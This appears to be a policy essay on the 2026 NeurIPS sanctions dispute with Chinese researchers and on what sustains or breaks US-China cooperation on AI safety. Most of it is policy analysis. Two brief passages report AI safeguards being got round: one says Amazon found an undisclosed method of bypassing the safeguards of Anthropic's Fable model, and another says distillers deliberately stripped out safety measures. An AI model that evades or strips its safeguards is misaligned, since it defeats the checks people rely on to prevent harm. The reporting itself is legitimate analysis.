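On 25 March the China Computer Federation, a professional society, asked Chinese researchers to stop submitting papers to NeurIPS and reviewing for it. It also threatened to remove NeurIPS from its list of recommended conferences unless the organisers quickly corrected their mistake, according to HK01's *國際學術會議NeurIPS依美國制裁名單禁投稿 多個中國機構反擊*. Chinese universities use that list to judge researchers' work, so removal would have made NeurIPS papers less valuable to those researchers. A day later, the Chinese Association of Automation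 said it would drop NeurIPS from its own list.

*China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (Tang, 2026) reports that the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation of scientists and engineers, first accused NeurIPS of bringing "political hegemony" into academic exchange. On 27 March, CAST stopped taking applications for grants to attend the conference. It also said that researchers applying to its programmes could no longer cite NeurIPS 2026 papers among their main achievements.

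NeurIPS reversed the policy later that day. In an apology on its *2026 Conference* page, NeurIPS says the handbook linked to a tool covering far more restrictions than the conference has to follow, and blames a miscommunication with its lawyers. Baptista reports for Reuters that the corrected rule was the one NeurIPS had applied before.

*The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* argues that China had leverage because the conference depends on Chinese papers and reviewers. This is plausible, since Tsinghua University contributed more papers than any other institution in 2025 and NeurIPS reversed course within hours of CAST's announcement. But researchers outside China had objected too. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, had announced that she would not review for NeurIPS, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*.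 If the link was a mistake, NeurIPS would presumably have corrected it anyway, though it might have taken longer than four days.

### Which sanctions bind a conference

Three American lists came up in the dispute, and only one of them gives a conference a legal reason to refuse a paper.

| List | Run by | What it restricts | Can it stop a conference from reviewing a paper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) List | Treasury | Nearly all dealings, including services | Possibly; the law is unsettled |
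| Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Companies List | Treasury | Trading the companies' shares and other securities | No |
| Entity List | Commerce Department | Supplying goods, software and technology covered by export rules | Not for ordinary research meant for open publication |

Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC are on the second list, so Americans may review their papers but not buy their shares. OFAC's tool shows the first two lists together, which led NeurIPS to threaten companies it had no duty to exclude. Journalists also mixed up the lists. A summary attached to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) wrongly puts Huawei on the SDN List, and other reports said the ban followed the Entity List.

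Tang counts about 873 Chinese entities on the SDN List, though the United States often uses the list against militants and drug traffickers rather than machine learning researchers.

Even for SDNs, it is unclear whether peer review is a forbidden service. In 2004 OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, reversed itself on a similar question. It had told the IEEE, an American engineering society that publishes many journals, that editing papers from embargoed countries required a licence. The Transmitter says the reversal let IEEE journals go on reviewing and copyediting papers from Iran, Iraq, Cuba, Libya and Sudan. Under the 2004 ruling, a reviewer may point out errors and ask for changes, and an editor may correct the language. An American who rewrites the substance of a paper, or effectively becomes a co-author, may still be providing a forbidden service.

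That ruling concerned countries under a trade embargo, and China is not one of them, so a Chinese university on none of the lists needs no exemption. For people and organisations on the SDN List, the 2004 ruling is a helpful comparison but doesn't settle the matter, and *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* says no court has settled it. Sanctions law exempts "informational materials" such as finished papers, but reviewers work on unfinished ones. In a 2024 settlement, OFAC accepted that, under narrow conditions, letting sanctioned people speak at a public conference was not a forbidden service. So OFAC might allow a talk and still object to the review of the paper behind it.

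NeurIPS avoided the question by continuing to exclude everyone on the SDN List. Its corrected policy, *Institutional Eligibility*, also excludes anyone NeurIPS "reasonably believes represents or is affiliated with" an SDN. The policy doesn't define "affiliated", so it might exclude a professor who has a minor post at a listed institute but did the research at her own university. It also places OFAC in the State Department, when OFAC is part of the Treasury Department, so a sanctions specialist may not have checked the text.

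Organisers have good reasons to go further than the law requires. OFAC can fine an organisation even for accidental violations, and deliberate ones can lead to prison, but nobody fines a conference for wrongly rejecting a Chinese paper. Checking each author's employer against the right list would be a lot of work for a conference that received 21,575 papers in 2025 and relies mostly on volunteers. A broad ban is simpler, and it mostly harms the authors. NeurIPS says it never meant to exceed its obligations, so it may have done so more from carelessness than caution.

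Organisers can also ask the government what the rules mean, or apply for a licence. Yasser Roudi, a professor at King's College London, told The Transmitter that NeurIPS could at least have told researchers whether it had tried.

Roudi and others would also accept moving conferences out of the United States. Moving only the meeting would not help. NeurIPS had already chosen Sydney for 2026, and the rules still applied because its foundation is in California. Moving the foundation would help more, but US sanctions bind American citizens wherever they are, so a foreign conference with American reviewers would still have to take the sanctions into account.

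### What did not reverse

CAST kept its measures after the apology, but as it explained them, they were milder than many reports suggested. According to 聯合新聞網's *中國科協：不資助學者參加2026年NeurIPS會議*, CAST would still not pay for anyone to attend in 2026, though researchers could go with other funding. Papers from 2025 and earlier keep their full credit. Researchers with a 2026 paper can ask the national society for the relevant field to assess it, and CAST will accept that society's decision. CAST has left the rules for 2027 and later open.

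The Wire China therefore goes too far in saying that CAST will not count 2026 papers. But credit for these papers is no longer automatic, and authors have to request it from a Chinese scientific society soon after several such societies condemned the conference.

CAST also said that submitting papers was a scholar's right and that it attached no political or moral meaning to the choice. But a Chinese scientist who had helped run the review process in earlier years told The Wire China that many of his peers would not submit, for fear that others would call it "politically incorrect" and that their careers would suffer. Another researcher was undecided, partly because his co-authors worked in different regions and companies and had different constraints. Most AI papers have several authors, so one worried co-author may be enough to prevent a submission.

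Some researchers at Chinese institutions stayed involved in NeurIPS. The organising committee that NeurIPS (2026) listed months after the dispute includes a tutorial chair from Peking University and a track chair from Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company.

It is too early to say how much the dispute affected NeurIPS 2026, which runs in Sydney from 6 to 12 December, with smaller meetings in Atlanta and Paris. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that the conference accepted 5,290 of its 21,575 submissions in 2025, or 24.5 percent. About 26,400 people registered that year. Comparable totals for 2026 do not appear to be public yet.

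NeurIPS received 477 proposals for its 2026 workshops, the smaller meetings held alongside the main programme, which was a significant increase on the previous year (NeurIPS, 2026). It accepted 102, compared with the 63 workshops held in 2025. But the 2026 conference has three sites instead of two, and the announcement doesn't give the number of proposals from China.

Total submissions would not reveal a boycott either, because they more than doubled between 2020 and 2025 and could easily rise again even if thousands of Chinese researchers stayed away. A better test would be the share of accepted papers with authors at Chinese institutions, compared with 2025 and with other big AI conferences in 2026. If that share fell only at NeurIPS, the dispute would be the obvious explanation.

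### NASA in 2013 and the IEEE in 2019

American organisers had made similar mistakes before. In 2013 NASA barred Chinese nationals, even those working at American universities, from a conference on planets outside the solar system at its Ames Research Center in California. The organisers cited a law, written by the Republican congressman Frank Wolf, that restricts NASA's dealings with China. Several prominent astronomers said they would boycott the meeting.

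Wolf then told NASA that it had misread his law. He wrote that the law restricted joint activities with the Chinese government and Chinese companies, and did not stop individual Chinese scientists from attending an international conference. NASA had also imposed its own temporary security rule on visitors from China. It reversed the decision in October, before the conference opened.

The IEEE case began in May 2019, when the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List. The IEEE told its editors that Huawei employees could no longer review papers for its journals but could still submit their own. Chinese scientists protested, and the China Computer Federation responded much as it would to NeurIPS seven years later. Within days the Commerce Department clarified that the export rules did not cover peer review, and the IEEE lifted the restriction.

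NASA excluded people because of their nationality, which is the hardest kind of exclusion to defend, while the IEEE and NeurIPS restricted people because of their employer. All three went further than the law required and quickly backed down once scientists protested.

The NeurIPS correction has the weakest legal backing of the three. The author of the law corrected NASA, and the department that enforces export controls corrected the IEEE. OFAC issued no comparable clarification in 2026, so NeurIPS relied on its own view of its legal duties. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* notes that this view could change if OFAC enforced the rules differently.

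Three quick reversals are weak evidence that exclusion is usually brief. These cases became famous because many people protested. If a journal editor quietly stops asking Huawei engineers for reviews, it doesn't make the news, and nobody knows how often this happens.

### What exclusion can cost

Organisers reversed all three bans within weeks, so the cases don't show what a long exclusion would do, but they give some idea of which losses are most likely.

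Shutting Chinese researchers out of conferences could cause Americans to miss some of their findings. A team from Alibaba's Qwen project won one of the best-paper awards at NeurIPS 2025 for work on the attention mechanism in large language models. Delip Rao, an AI researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Wire China that innovations from DeepSeek and Qwen had changed practices across the industry. But AI researchers usually post their papers online for free, often before a conference has reviewed them. Americans could therefore still read most of an excluded team's work, though fewer might notice it. This loss is probably smaller in AI than in fields where journals control access.

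**Weaker peer review.** NeurIPS reports that it used 21,921 technical reviewers in 2025, roughly one for each paper submitted. If a fifth of them refused to review and submissions stayed the same, the others would have 25 percent more work. If submissions also fell by a fifth, the workload of each remaining reviewer would not change. The China Computer Federation asked its members to stop both reviewing and submitting, so the threat to the review system was smaller than it looked. The worst outcome for a conference would be for researchers to keep submitting papers, which help their careers, but stop doing unpaid reviews.

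The IEEE publishes journals on wireless communications, a field in which Huawei is one of the leading companies. The IEEE's 2019 rule barred Huawei's reviewers while still allowing its papers, so other people would have had to do more of the reviewing without Huawei's expertise.

**Separate standards.** The 2026 dispute has already had some effect here. The Wire China reports that CAST and other national bodies approached the organisers of Chinese AI conferences within weeks about making the conferences more competitive. A commentary on the website of the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, said China's response might help it create its own high-level conferences and journals sooner.

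Separate conferences would become a problem if each country's researchers mainly followed their own conferences' rules about evidence. NeurIPS has a track for new tests and datasets, where researchers from both countries can argue over whether a test measures what it is supposed to. Two separate systems could end up with different tests, and Americans would then find a Chinese company's safety results harder to judge. More good conferences in China would not be bad in themselves, and foreigners could attend them.

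A complete split is unlikely soon, because publishers also need Chinese authors. The director of the New York-based Association for Computing Machinery told The Wire China that 40 percent of the roughly 40,000 articles it published in 2025 had a corresponding author in China, twice the share in 2020.

**Fewer personal contacts.** About 24,500 people attended the San Diego part of NeurIPS 2025. Much of what they gain there, such as news of failed experiments and job offers, is not in the papers. CAST's refusal to pay for travel therefore does damage even if Chinese researchers submit as many papers as before. It probably hurts students and less wealthy universities most, since a company like Alibaba can pay for travel itself. The three cases include no measure of this loss, which would be hard to separate from the effect of visa refusals.

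### The case for excluding some companies

Most objections to the March handbook concerned scientists who had done nothing wrong. The case for excluding certain companies is stronger. In 2021 the US Treasury put SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, on its list of military-linked companies, and said SenseTime had developed face-recognition software that could identify Uighurs. SenseTime denied the accusation. If the Treasury was right, a conference that accepts SenseTime's papers gives expert advice and prestige to a business that helps a government persecute a minority, and makes it easier for that business to recruit. A private organisation may reasonably refuse to provide these benefits, even if the law doesn't require it to.

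Supporters of limits can make a similar argument about the military, since reviewers may improve a civilian method that a company later adapts for weapons. They can add that the penalty falls on the employer, because its scientists stay free to work elsewhere.

Exclusion would not stop a company from learning, which weakens this argument. SenseTime's engineers could still read every paper at NeurIPS, because the conference publishes them openly. They would lose the reviewers' comments, the recognition and some chances to hire people, and other researchers would have fewer chances to question SenseTime about its work. None of the three cases shows that a ban prevented any surveillance or military use, but the bans ended too soon for a fair test.

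The sanctions lists are also a crude way to choose whom to exclude. In December 2025 NeurIPS gave its Test of Time award to Faster R-CNN, a 2015 paper on finding objects in images, and honoured its late co-author Jian Sun, who later became chief scientist of Megvii. Four months after the award, the first version of the handbook would have barred his former colleagues there. A supporter of the ban could rightly say that this is how academic knowledge reaches a surveillance company, while an opponent could rightly say that the field would be worse off without the people who work at such companies. A company's presence on the list doesn't show which of these concerns should prevail.

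Organisers could instead judge each paper on its content. NeurIPS already had 641 ethics reviewers in 2025. They could recommend rejecting a paper on identifying ethnic groups by their faces, even if it came from a university that isn't on any list, and let through a SenseTime paper about medical scans. A conference could also accept a company's papers but refuse its sponsorship and recruiting stand, which would deny the company some prestige while keeping its research.

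Neither approach would satisfy someone who wants nothing to do with the company. The honest course for them is to exclude named firms openly, give the evidence, and apply the same standard to American companies that sell surveillance or weapons technology. That would be harder than linking to a government search tool, and organisers could not claim that the law required the exclusion.

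## What makes cooperation between rivals last or break

The conference bans of 2013, 2019 and 2026 ended quickly, but other breaks between rivals have been permanent, even when both sides had gained from cooperating. Cooperation can end because one side expects to do better by cheating, or because the two sides quarrel about something else, even if nobody has cheated. A simple model from game theory, the mathematical study of choices that affect other people's choices, explains cheating fairly well but is much less useful for unrelated quarrels.

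### A model of cheating

The numbers in this example are made up. Suppose two countries each promise to delay any AI model that fails a safety test. Every year, each country either keeps its promise or secretly breaks it.

- If both keep the promise, each gets 3 points.
- If one cheats and the other doesn't, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets nothing.
- If both cheat, each gets 1.

If the two countries had to choose only once, both would cheat, because cheating gets a country more points whatever the other does. Each would then get 1 point instead of the 3 it would get if both cooperated. Repeating the game can prevent this, because a country that cheats today may lose years of cooperation.

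Let d be the weight a country gives to next year compared with this year. If d is 0.9, a point next year is worth 0.9 points now, and a point the year after is worth 0.81. Suppose it takes k years to discover cheating, and that the discovery ends cooperation for good. A cheater gets 5 points a year for k years and 1 point a year after that, while an honest country gets 3 points every year. Honesty pays at least as well when:

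3 ÷ (1 − d) ≥ [5 × (1 − d^k) + 1 × d^k] ÷ (1 − d)

This simplifies to:

d^k ≥ (5 − 3) ÷ (5 − 1) = 0.5

| Years before discovery (k) | Lowest d at which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 8 | 0.92 |

So faster detection helps cooperation last. A country with a d of 0.6 will keep its promise if its rival would catch it cheating within a year, but will cheat if detection would take two years. This is the main practical argument for research on verification.

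Cooperation also becomes harder if leaders believe one side will soon win outright, because d depends on both their patience and whether they expect the game to continue. Suppose patience alone would give a d of 0.9. Cooperation then holds even if cheating takes six years to detect. If leaders also see a 30 percent chance each year that one side wins and the promises stop mattering, d falls to 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63, and cooperation fails unless cheating is detected within a year. Cooperation would be weaker still if cheating made victory more likely.

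In the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) says that American policymakers gave almost no support to formal talks with China because they saw AI as a "winner-takes-all race". His colleague Scott Kennedy thinks the Chinese see several races and care more about putting AI into factories, robots and everyday devices.

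If Kennedy is right, China has more reason than the United States to value future cooperation. But Daniel Remler, who took part in the 2024 Geneva talks for the State Department, doubts that China is uninterested in the most advanced AI. He says its leading labs are short of computing power and that some of their leaders have said they may never catch up. In that case, China may also want the most advanced AI and fear that the United States will get there first, which would lead both sides to place little value on future cooperation.

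A frightening new AI model can also make cooperation easier. Mythos, Anthropic's hacking-capable model, probably strengthened the belief that AI could be decisive, but it was also one reason the Trump administration decided to talk to China. In the game-theory model, a greater shared danger lowers the payoff each side gets when both cheat. If that payoff were −3 instead of 1, cooperation would hold with d as low as 0.25 when detection takes a year.

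The temptation to cheat also depends on what the agreement covers. If cheating earned 3.5 points instead of 5, the threshold would be 0.2. A promise to warn a rival about an escaped AI agent is probably closer to this case, because a country that stays silent avoids embarrassment but gains little else. A promise to delay a powerful model is harder to keep because a company could lose its market and a government could lose a weapon.

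### What the Cold War precedents show

The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 was meant to make cheating easier to detect. A 1974 treaty limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but neither country had ratified it, and the Reagan administration suspected the Soviets of exceeding the limit. Scientists could estimate the size of an explosion from how much the ground shook, but the estimate depended on the local rock. So each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site.

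The two governments agreed on detailed verification rules in 1990, and the treaty took effect that December. Bucknall and colleagues credit the experiment with helping to advance arms control. Better measurements also reduce false accusations, which matters a great deal if one accusation can end an agreement. But relations were already improving under Mikhail Gorbachev, so the experiment was partly a result of that improvement and doesn't fully explain what followed.

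When the United States shared its designs for nuclear weapon locks in the early 1960s, it didn't need to worry about cheating, because it benefited even if Moscow gave nothing in return. This kind of cooperation is the most durable because it doesn't depend on either side keeping a bargain.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 has lasted much longer than the model would predict, given how some members behaved. International inspectors missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme until after the Gulf War of 1991. Members still extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995, and in 1997 the inspection agency adopted tougher rules that members could choose to accept. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, but the other members stayed.

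In the model, cheating ends cooperation for good, but governments can repair an agreement after someone cheats. Washington and Moscow had good reason to repair the nonproliferation agreement, because they still benefited from having few nuclear powers even when a few countries cheated. An agreement between only two countries is more fragile because it ends when either one leaves.

The Open Skies Treaty on surveillance flights failed even though violations were easy to see. It took effect in 2002 with thorough safeguards. Bucknall and colleagues note that the country under observation could inspect the aircraft before take-off or insist on supplying its own. The treaty survived Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014. But the United States accused Russia of restricting flights over Kaliningrad and near Georgia, and Russia complained about American restrictions. The United States left in November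 2020 and Russia in December 2021.

The problem was that the treaty was worth less to the United States, which has excellent spy satellites, than to its European allies, many of which wanted Washington to stay in. Slow detection was not to blame, since Washington knew about the Russian restrictions almost at once. In the model, lowering the value of mutual cooperation from 3 points to 2 raises the lowest workable d from 0.50 to 0.75, even when detection takes only a year. An AI agreement could fail in the same way if one government came to think it could learn everything it needed by spying.

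Rivals that depend on each other can keep cooperating even when trust is low. Bucknall and colleagues cite the International Space Station, which the United States and Russia kept running after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Neither could easily operate the station without the other's equipment. AI safety talks have not made the United States and China depend on each other in this way, so either government can leave the talks and lose almost nothing.

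### Channels that China suspended over Taiwan

China suspended climate talks with the United States and cancelled three sets of military talks on 5 August 2022, days after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. The two governments had held only one round of those talks, eight months earlier.

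Beijing accused Washington of breaking its commitments on Taiwan, and showed its displeasure by stopping talks on climate and nuclear weapons that Washington valued. Neither side had broken a promise on those two subjects. Bill Drexel described this use of talks to show displeasure just after the Bletchley summit. The tactic works best when the other government wants the talks more, so each side has a reason to hide how much it wants them.

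Some suspensions lasted longer than others. Climate talks resumed after Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Bali in November 2022, about three months after China suspended them. Military talks resumed only after the two presidents met at Woodside in November 2023, where they also agreed to discuss AI. China also kept cooperating on some issues while it suspended talks on others. Four months after it suspended the arms control talks, Xi joined Biden in affirming human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

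These breaks are a bad sign for the AI incident channel, because the two governments would need it most during a crisis over Taiwan. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, even though a telephone line was available. A written duty to answer might help a little, and so might having technical staff run the line, since their conversations carry less political meaning than a call between ministers.

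### Three rounds of chip rules

Export controls have put longer and steadier pressure on AI cooperation than Taiwan has. The United States introduced controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment on 7 October 2022 and strengthened them on 17 October 2023, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules*. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains that the 2023 rules covered less capable chips and more kinds of chipmaking equipment. They also extended licence requirements to 43 countries to stop Chinese buyers from going through intermediaries.

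Chinese companies then turned to renting computing time on advanced AI chips, which appeared to be lawful even though buying the chips was not. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of these chips, partly because data centres there could sell computing time to Chinese customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster*.

The Commerce Department announced a rule against this on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will give Chinese companies remote access to a large amount of computing power. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance" in one data centre or a linked group. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip,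 scores about 15,800 on that measure, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Providers already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

Here are the main American measures beside the state of the talks:

| Date | American measure or accusation | What happened to talks |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | Broad controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | Biden and Xi met five weeks later; climate talks resumed |
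| 17 October 2023 | Wider chip controls | China attended Bletchley two weeks later; the presidents agreed on AI talks in November |
| April 2026 | White House memo on distillation | The presidents agreed on an AI dialogue in May |
| 12–30 June 2026 | Suspension of foreigners' access to two Anthropic models | Planning for talks was under way in July |
| 8 September 2026 | FBI and two other agencies accuse Chinese developers of distillation | The AI dialogue met on 20 September |
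| October 2026 | Sanctions on five Chinese companies; ban on Chinese AI in civilian agencies | China protested and asked to continue the dialogue |
| 16–19 November 2026 | Limits on renting advanced chips | The presidents met on 19 November; no separate AI session is confirmed |

None of these measures visibly stopped the talks. The clearest example is from October 2026, when China's commerce ministry demanded an end to the restrictions and, in the same statement, urged Washington to "make good use" of the AI dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). After the November rule, the ministry threatened countermeasures but also called for consultation, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

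China may now have less reason to suspend talks on AI safety because it has better ways to retaliate, such as cutting off minerals that American factories need. It controls much of the world's supply of rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that China's suspension of an export ban on three other minerals, including gallium, was due to expire in late November.

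But the table makes cooperation look more successful than it was, because talks can take place and still achieve very little. Four people who attended the Geneva meeting told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls on chips. Those controls hadn't prevented the meeting, but they took up much of the conversation.

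The dates may also mislead because governments choose when to announce restrictions. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* cites American media reports that Trump had put off tougher chip limits, and quotes him as saying he didn't think "you want to insult China just before you get there". If governments delay their harshest measures until after a summit, or never announce them, the record can't show whether those measures would have stopped the summit.

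### Accusations of distillation

The White House's science office alleged in an April 2026 memo that Chinese groups were running "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, according to the Los Angeles Times. The office also said the groups deliberately stripped out safety measures. It didn't accuse Beijing of endorsing the copying, which left room for the two governments to discuss it much as they might discuss smuggling.

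Distillation fits the model of cheating well because outsiders find it hard to prove. A lab may notice thousands of suspicious accounts sending carefully chosen questions, but it can't see who trained a new model on the answers. A rival model with similar abilities may not appear until months later, and its developer can say it reached the same result independently.

Theft of trade secrets is easier to prove, but Beijing rejects both accusations in much the same way. The October sanctions targeted companies linked to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. AP's *China opposes US sanctions on five firms linked to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that a jury convicted him in January of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage. A judge later threw out the espionage charges, a decision the Justice Department is appealing, and sentenced him to 12 months in prison. China's commerce ministry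 said the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets.

These disputes make joint testing harder. Testers question a model and record its answers, which is also how a company would copy the model through distillation. An American lab that suspects its Chinese competitors of distillation will be reluctant to give Chinese testers generous access. The partners could limit the number of questions, since a few thousand answers would probably help a copier only modestly. But answers about dangerous subjects may be valuable even in small numbers, so a limit would not be enough for the most sensitive tests.

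### The suspension of two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreign nationals both inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* says the order was the first time the US is known to have used export controls on a particular frontier model.

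The government was worried about a method for bypassing Fable's safeguards. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that Amazon had found it. Anthropic replied that the flaws it had seen uncovered this way were minor and that other public models could find them too. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after working with the company for two weeks.

The order applied to Britain, whose AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before release, as much as to China. It had no obvious effect on the planned talks with Beijing, and Anthropic did not offer its models in China anyway.

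But a similar order could interrupt future joint testing. A Chinese or British scientist halfway through a test of Fable would have had to stop that evening, without knowing when the work would resume. Partners can reduce this risk by testing open-weight models, as the network of safety institutes did with Llama, or by sharing methods while each country tests its own models. They would learn less from either option than from a joint test of the most capable system.

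### Do export controls encourage bargaining or destroy trust?

Supporters of export controls can argue that China has a reason to bargain only if the United States has something it wants, most obviously computing power. Remler says many Chinese technologists were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair", and he attributes China's lag to a lack of computing power. Drexel suggested in 2023 that if China can't catch up, it might also prefer international rules that slow the leader down.

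There is some evidence for this. Xi asked for looser chip controls in September 2026, and China combined its protests in October and November with requests for more talks. But there is no public sign that Beijing has offered a specific safety measure in return for chips. It also dismissed an American proposal for a coordinated slowdown, which is unsurprising since a slowdown that binds both countries equally would keep China behind.

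Beijing has also turned down some of the chips it could have had. *Trump and Xi already talked AI guardrails once this year* (Stan, 2026) reports that Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each. By July very few had shipped, and in September Chinese customs was still blocking them. China probably wants to protect its own chipmakers, and older American chips may not be worth depending on the United States for. If so, Washington has less to bargain with than it seems to, and it will have less each year as Chinese chips improve.

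Opponents argue that the controls make every American proposal look like part of a plan to hold China back. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a technology as "a trap". The Geneva talks largely fit this argument.

The November rule gave Beijing a further reason for distrust. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department previously advised that export rules did not cover providing computing power as a service. The department now says its rules have prohibited providing this service to Chinese companies since 2023, according to National Law Review. Whatever the legal merits, a government that reinterprets an old rule this way will find it harder to convince a rival that its promises will keep their meaning.

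But distrust existed long before the chip rules, and China's secrecy contributes to it. American officials also regret earlier bargains with China. The Los Angeles Times cites China's entry into the World Trade Organization and the Obama administration's agreements on hacking, which officials now think put American companies at a disadvantage.

So far, export controls seem to have given China a reason to talk, but mostly about the controls themselves. The record doesn't show that they have made China more cooperative on safety, and the Geneva meeting suggests they can make it less cooperative. The controls may still be worth having for military reasons, and a lead in AI may be worth more to the United States than a safety agreement.

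### Trading safety for chips, or keeping them apart

The two governments already trade export controls for other things. In September 2025, Washington extended its export controls to any company at least half owned by companies on certain American blacklists. Two months later, after trade talks with China, it suspended the rule for a year (Cassidy Levy Kent, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*, 2025). Beijing therefore has good reason to think the controls are negotiable, even when American officials justify them on national security grounds.

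In theory, linking two agreements can make both stronger, because a country that cheats has more to lose. Go back to the made-up payoffs and add a trade deal in which honesty pays 3 points a year, cheating pays 3.5 and a breakdown pays 1. Suppose that cheating on either deal ends both after one round. A country that cheats on both gets 8.5 points once and 2 a year afterwards, while honesty brings 6 a year. Cooperation now holds when d is at least:

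(8.5 − 6) ÷ (8.5 − 2) ≈ 0.38

The safety agreement alone needed a d of 0.50, so linking it to the trade deal makes it easier to sustain. But this calculation assumes that the deals end only when one side cheats. If a dispute over tariffs or Taiwan can also end them, linkage exposes the safety agreement to disputes elsewhere in the relationship. In 2022, for example, China suspended climate talks with the United States over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

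Sun Chenghao, a Tsinghua scholar, proposed discussing chip exports in separate meetings to improve the atmosphere. The few examples so far mildly support him. In Geneva, where the Chinese delegation raised the chip rules, the two sides issued no joint statement. The May 2026 summit led to the AI dialogue, and the American trade representative said nobody discussed chip controls there, according to Stan. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* notes that chips were also missing from Trump's opening remarks and China's account of the Shenzhen summit. But these meetings differed in many other ways, above all in who attended, so whether chips came up may not explain the different outcomes.

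Complete separation would be difficult anyway, because Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the American side in both the trade talks and the AI dialogue. According to WilmerHale, the Commerce Department described the newest chip rule, issued in November, as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Chinese officials are unlikely to forget his department's role when they discuss AI safety with him. But Bessent may be able to offer changes to the rule, which a purely technical delegation could not.

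The best arrangement probably depends on what each side has to give up. An incident channel or a shared definition of an accident helps both countries and requires little from either, so neither should have to make concessions to get it. Linking it to chips only creates an excuse for delay. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* quotes George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, as saying the two sides may want to begin with something relatively easy and build trust from there. He was talking about farm trade, but the same reasoning applies to the simpler parts of AI safety.

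Some measures would burden one side much more than the other. A delay before the release of powerful open-weight models, for example, would fall mainly on Chinese companies, and Beijing would probably want compensation. If Washington gave China chips in return, it would take a serious risk, because it couldn't get them back if China later broke its promise. Renting out computing power would be safer. Under the November rule, Washington could license a limited amount for a limited time and let the licence expire if China stopped complying. A Chinese company might still train a dangerous model before the licence expired, so this arrangement would require fast and reliable verification, which doesn't yet exist.

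### Talks that rest on two leaders

The AI dialogue of 2026 depends heavily on the personal relationship between Trump and Xi. According to NDTV, Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would "never have a problem" while both were in charge. Xi told Trump that diplomacy between heads of state was "irreplaceable".

Contact between the two leaders helps because they can overrule officials who would rather not talk, and because very little can happen in China without Xi's approval. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that Beijing sees Trump as a check on people in Washington who want a harder line. Guo Shan of Hutong Research, a consultancy, said that without such contact the two sides would not have extended their tariff truce to January 2027. Good relations between the leaders also give each of them more to lose by being the one who ends the talks.

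But Trump has only about two years left in office, and the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. Guo thinks this has already reduced Trump's ability to deliver what he promises. Zhu Feng, an international relations scholar at Nanjing University, doubts that the friendship will change America's basic decision to compete with China. The November chip rule supports Zhu's view, since Trump's own administration issued it two days before he flew to Shenzhen.

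In the model, a change of leader matters because it lowers the chance that cooperation will continue. Suppose Beijing normally has a d of 0.9 but thinks there is an even chance that the next American president will drop the dialogue. Its d then falls to 0.45 for the year of the handover, below the threshold of 0.50 that applies even if detection takes only a year. Real governments don't calculate like this, but Chinese officials may well hesitate to promise major concessions to an administration whose successor might not reciprocate.

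The AI dialogue has already lapsed once after a change of president. Sullivan says that he urged Trump's incoming team to continue it and that the team didn't seem particularly interested. Mythos changed the administration's mind more than a year later, according to the Los Angeles Times, so the friendship between the presidents doesn't fully explain the revival. A new president who disliked Xi might still want to talk after a similar scare, but officials could start talking sooner if they had kept a channel open than if they had to set one up during an emergency.
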